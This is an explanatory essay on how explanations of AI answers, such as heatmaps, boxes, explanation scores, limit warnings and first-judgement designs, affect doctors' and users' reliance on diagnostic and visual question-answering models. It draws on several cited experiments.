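*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reported that trust and confidence rose when the AI gave explanations similar to a dermatologist's. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), reported more accurate diagnoses as well. Eye tracking can record whether doctors look at a marked feature and for how long, which ratings can't. But a long look could mean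 that the doctor is checking the feature carefully or finds it confusing.

Highlights often slow people down. In the age-guessing experiment, people took 5.9 seconds per photograph when they saw the network's guesses with heatmaps, and 5.2 seconds when they saw the guesses alone. The doctors in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues also took longer with heatmaps. Müller cites other experiments in which heatmaps slowed people down or overloaded them, and professional AI developers had the same difficulty.

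A few extra seconds may be worth spending to catch a cancer, but they add up over thousands of scans. A highlight seems most likely to save time during the search, because the reader can go straight to the marked spot. Fok and Weld also count it as complementary performance when decisions take fewer resources, so a box that helped radiologists find nodules faster could be worthwhile even if they found no more of them. Researchers would need to check that radiologists were not saving time by searching the rest of the lung less carefully.

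## Presenting highlights so that people rely on the right answers

After choosing a model, a hospital can still choose how to present its answers to doctors. It could add text to the heatmaps. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, this helped when right answers came with good explanations and wrong answers came with poor ones. Other designs are meant to reduce particular mistakes.

| Design | Mistake it should prevent | How it should work |
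|---|---|---|
| A warning about the model's limits | Accepting wrong answers | People know how the model fails and watch for it |
| A score for each explanation | Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones | The score is higher when the answer is more likely to be right |
| An answer read only from the highlighted box | Trusting a box that had nothing to do with the answer | The model cannot read the rest of the image when it writes the answer |
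| A first judgement before the advice | Accepting an answer without examining the image | People have a reading of their own to compare with the model's |
| Highlights for rival answers | Accepting a wrong answer because the highlight is in a sensible place | People see what would distinguish one answer from another |
| Confidence shown with the highlight | Accepting answers the model is unsure of | People check low-confidence answers more carefully |
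| No highlight where placement predicts nothing | Either mistake | People do not see a sign that would mislead them |

### Warnings and examples

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists statements about a model's goals and limits among the ways to reduce over-reliance, and such warnings take little effort to add. In October 2025, Ventura and colleagues tested whether this information improved the trust judgements of 418 UK adults. Each participant first received one of five introductions. Then, for each of 15 skin lesions, they saw the picture, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a heatmap, and a reliability score, which was low when the picture was unlike the model's training data.

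| Introduction | What it added to the basic instructions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | No example predictions |
| Positive | Two predictions the model was confident about |
| Negative | Two predictions it was not confident about |
| Both | One of each |
| Limits | One of each, and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction and the heatmap |

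The examples made little difference, whether positive or negative. Surprisingly, the clearest difference was that people whose introduction covered the system's limits trusted individual predictions more than people given the minimal introduction (0.73 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). Being open about flaws may have made the system seem more honest. But people who saw both examples without the warning about limits averaged 0.71, not reliably different from either group, so the warning itself may have contributed little.

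Ventura and colleagues assessed calibration against six measures of the model's performance. The limits group and the minimal group differed in how well their trust in individual predictions was calibrated on three of the six.

The cases people saw seemed to matter more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 lesions, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions was calibrated, while the introduction added about 3%. Some of that 31% comes from the way calibration was calculated. If everyone rated every prediction 0.70, people whose set contained more errors would still be worse calibrated. In the trust ratings themselves, the set accounted for 6% of the variation and the introduction for another 5%.

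Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. Training that gives people the correct diagnosis after each case might work better. Participants made trust judgements but never had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would improve decisions. It also can't show whether the heatmap helped, because everyone saw the same kind of display.

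### Scores for explanations

Unlike a warning about the model as a whole, a score can differ from one answer to the next. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) proposed two scores for vision-language models' written explanations.

Visual Fidelity measures whether the details in an explanation are in the picture. A language model turns the explanation into yes/no questions, such as "Is there a clock on the building?" A vision-language model then answers them using the picture. The score is the share of questions it answers "yes".

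Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. Software first hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation. A language model then turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo shows noon", and another model estimates the probability that the explanation implies each statement. The score is the probability for the answer being explained divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the answers.

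In one example, a model answered "noon" to a question about a photograph when the right answer was "afternoon". Its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it. The explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with 0.72, and the other options were close to zero, so Contrastiveness was about 0.98/1.71, or 57%. Visual Fidelity was 50% because some of the details were wrong. The product of the two is a combined score of about 29%, which would give a user reason to be careful.

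To test the scores on people, He and colleagues chose 100 questions about pictures, half of which LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly. Thirty people saw each display, and each person marked ten answers as correct, incorrect or "unsure". They could not see the pictures, because the researchers were interested in users, such as blind people, who depend on a model to describe what is in front of them.

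| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 79% | 61% | 14% | 59.1% |
| Explanation and Visual Fidelity | 83% | 59% | 10% | 62.9% |
| Explanation and Contrastiveness | 85% | 57% | 9% | 64.1% |
| Explanation and combined score | 81% | 45% | 9% | 70.2% |
| Explanation and a random number | 69% | 51% | 18% | 59.9% |

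The share of right answers that people accepted can be calculated from the paper's other figures. The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced both kinds of mistake. People did about equally well when the same numbers appeared under another label, such as general confidence in the explanation.

The benefit could be much smaller for people who can see the image. A doctor with the X-ray on the screen can check for themselves whether the lower left lung is cloudy, so they would learn less from Visual Fidelity. Contrastiveness might still help if it showed that the explanation fits a collapsed lung as well as it fits pneumonia. Another limit is that the scores apply to text, and a heatmap contains no written claims to check.

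The Visual Fidelity checks used GPT-4o, a stronger model than LLaVA-1.5. On the 500 questions from which the researchers drew the 100, GPT-4o was right 91.0% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 69.6%, so showing people GPT-4o's answer might have helped them more than showing the score did. But the score does not depend entirely on having a stronger checker. When GPT-4o checked its own explanations on these questions, Visual Fidelity was still higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, though the gap was only about half as large as for LLaVA-1.5.

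### An answer read from the box

Another approach is to build the highlight into the way the model answers, so that it can't draw a sensible box after using something else. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, did this for questions about scanned documents, such as "What is the name of the University?" Their system works in four steps:

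1. It divides the page into patches and estimates how relevant each one is to the question. These estimates form the question heatmap.
2. It uses the heatmap to predict a box around the answer.
3. It crops the page to that box and enlarges the crop.
4. It reads the crop and writes the answer without access to the rest of the page.

The box is therefore faithful in a limited sense. Words outside it can't reach the last step, although the whole page affects where the box goes. The answer depends less strictly on the heatmap than on the box. Blanking out the most relevant parts of the heatmap lowered accuracy on one set of documents only from 33.5% to 28.1%.

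On the same documents, the box covered an average of 70% of the correct region when the answer was right and 13% when it was wrong. Its placement had high diagnostic value, as we would expect from a model that can read only what is in the box. The model can still misread the right text. Asked for a 1987 expense, one version put the box in the right place but answered 10,646 instead of 10,596. A person can catch this mistake by reading the text in the box, but it is harder to catch a mistake when a heatmap highlights a cloudy patch of lung.

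The design made the model less accurate. On a larger set of documents, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary model of the same family. Some of that gap may come from resolution, because the ordinary model divided each page into eight times as many patches. At these rates, a person would have to catch 39 wrong answers in 100 instead of 20, and then find the correct answers on the page.

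Seventeen unpaid volunteers, 11 of them students, tried the system. They first saw six answers, four right and two wrong, with the heatmap and box. They correctly judged 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones. For six more questions, the researchers hid the model's answer and asked people to work it out from the highlights. People identified the model's answer 88% of the time when it was right and 15% when it was wrong.

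These results are encouraging, but nobody judged answers without highlights. The volunteers could see the whole page and may have spotted many of the errors by reading it. The first part also included only 34 judgements of wrong answers, two from each person.

The volunteers then rated statements from 1 to 7. They agreed that the box helped them verify answers (6.0) and that they would double-check an answer even if the evidence looked strong (5.8). Indrehus and colleagues take the second rating as a sign that highlights support checking without creating blind trust. But that rating reflects what people expect to do, and someone with 200 invoices to process may glance at a neat box and move on. To find out what people actually do, researchers would have to record whether they look outside the box and compare how many wrong answers they accept with and without the box.

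### A first judgement before the advice

Even a good highlight can't help people who ignore it and accept the answer. Cognitive forcing designs try to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, an early test of this idea with AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, each with its estimated reduction in carbohydrates and similarity in flavour.

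The 199 participants, recruited online, worked under one of six conditions. One group had no AI. Two saw the advice immediately, one of them with a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The other three used forcing designs:

- One group made a decision first, then saw the advice and could change it.
- Another waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
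- The third saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were also the least liked. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than others, so a design that works on average may do little for the users who check least.

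The task used images, but the explanations were lists and figures, so the study did not test whether forcing makes people examine a highlight more carefully. *Who Goes First?* (2022) came closer to medical practice by testing when to show AI advice to veterinary radiologists. Some saw the AI's findings with the X-ray, while others saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with it more, even when it was wrong. They also rated it as more useful and more often sought a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Radiologists who had already made a diagnosis seemed more likely to disregard the advice, which protects them from the AI's mistakes but could also lead them to ignore a correct warning. The experiment varied when radiologists saw the advice and did not isolate the effect of a highlight.

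### Rival answers, confidence and missing highlights

A first judgement may not help when the doctor and the model both mistake the same patch of collapsed lung for pneumonia. To address this, the screen could show highlights for rival answers, either as one heatmap for "pneumonia" and another for "collapsed lung", or as a single contrastive heatmap of the regions that favour one diagnosis over the other.

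Suppose the cloudy patch adds 3 points to the model's scores for both "pneumonia" and "collapsed lung". Both ordinary heatmaps will highlight it, but it cancels out in the contrastive one. A windpipe pulled to one side, which can be a sign of a collapsed lung, might add 2 points to "collapsed lung" and none to "pneumonia". It would stand out in the contrastive heatmap and give the doctor something specific to check.

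The design fails if the right diagnosis is not among the rivals. It also fails if the diagnoses differ only in how the same patch looks, because the heatmap can't show that difference. The results for Contrastiveness give the idea some indirect support, but they come from people who read written explanations and could not see the image. A direct test would show all the doctors the same model answers, but give some doctors one heatmap and others a heatmap for each rival.

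Researchers have tested showing confidence scores together with explanations on images. Grad-CAM added little to the scores in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, and *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found that the combination reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

A confidence score also helps only if it is higher for right answers. The skin-lesion display deliberately included conflicting scores. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 and the heatmap overlapped 90% with an expert's outline, but the reliability score was only 11. A person needs to know which of these numbers best predicts errors. For vision-language models, agreement among repeated answers predicted errors better than the neatness of attention did, so a designer might show the level of agreement instead.

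A developer can also leave out highlights for the kinds of question where their placement does little to show whether the answer is right. He et al. suggest that future systems could learn when to show or hide explanations, but they did not test this.

The developer should make this choice for each kind of question, because hiding individual heatmaps that look strange would remove the ones that warn doctors about errors. Doctors also need to know why a highlight is missing. In the lung cancer experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, an X-ray without a box meant that the system had found nothing, and a doctor could easily assume the same when a heatmap is withheld.

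### What caution costs

People can accept fewer wrong answers simply by accepting fewer answers. The random numbers in the experiment by He and colleagues contained no information, yet people who saw them accepted 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than people who saw the explanation alone. They also accepted 9 points fewer right answers. Some of these became rejections, and others became "unsure".

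Half of the answers in that experiment were right. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 70% of the time, then out of every 100 answers, the random numbers would lead them to accept about 3 fewer wrong ones and 6 or 7 fewer right ones. This might be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than twice as much harm as failing to accept a right one. Missing a cancer may well be that much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The combined score avoided this trade-off, because people accepted far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. A test of any design should therefore count both kinds of mistake, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does.

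Forcing designs also often make a system less usable and less satisfying, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which reviews this work. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) argues that making clinicians read each image independently, or delaying the AI's findings, reduces the efficiency that AI could offer. A 30-second wait on each of 100 X-rays adds 50 minutes to a doctor's day if they can't use the time for something else. Asking doctors for their own judgement first adds less time if they would have read the whole image anyway, but it removes most of the benefit of a box meant to shorten the search.

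A hospital could save doctors time by requiring a first judgement from them only when the model's repeated answers disagree. But doctors would then check the other cases less, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.
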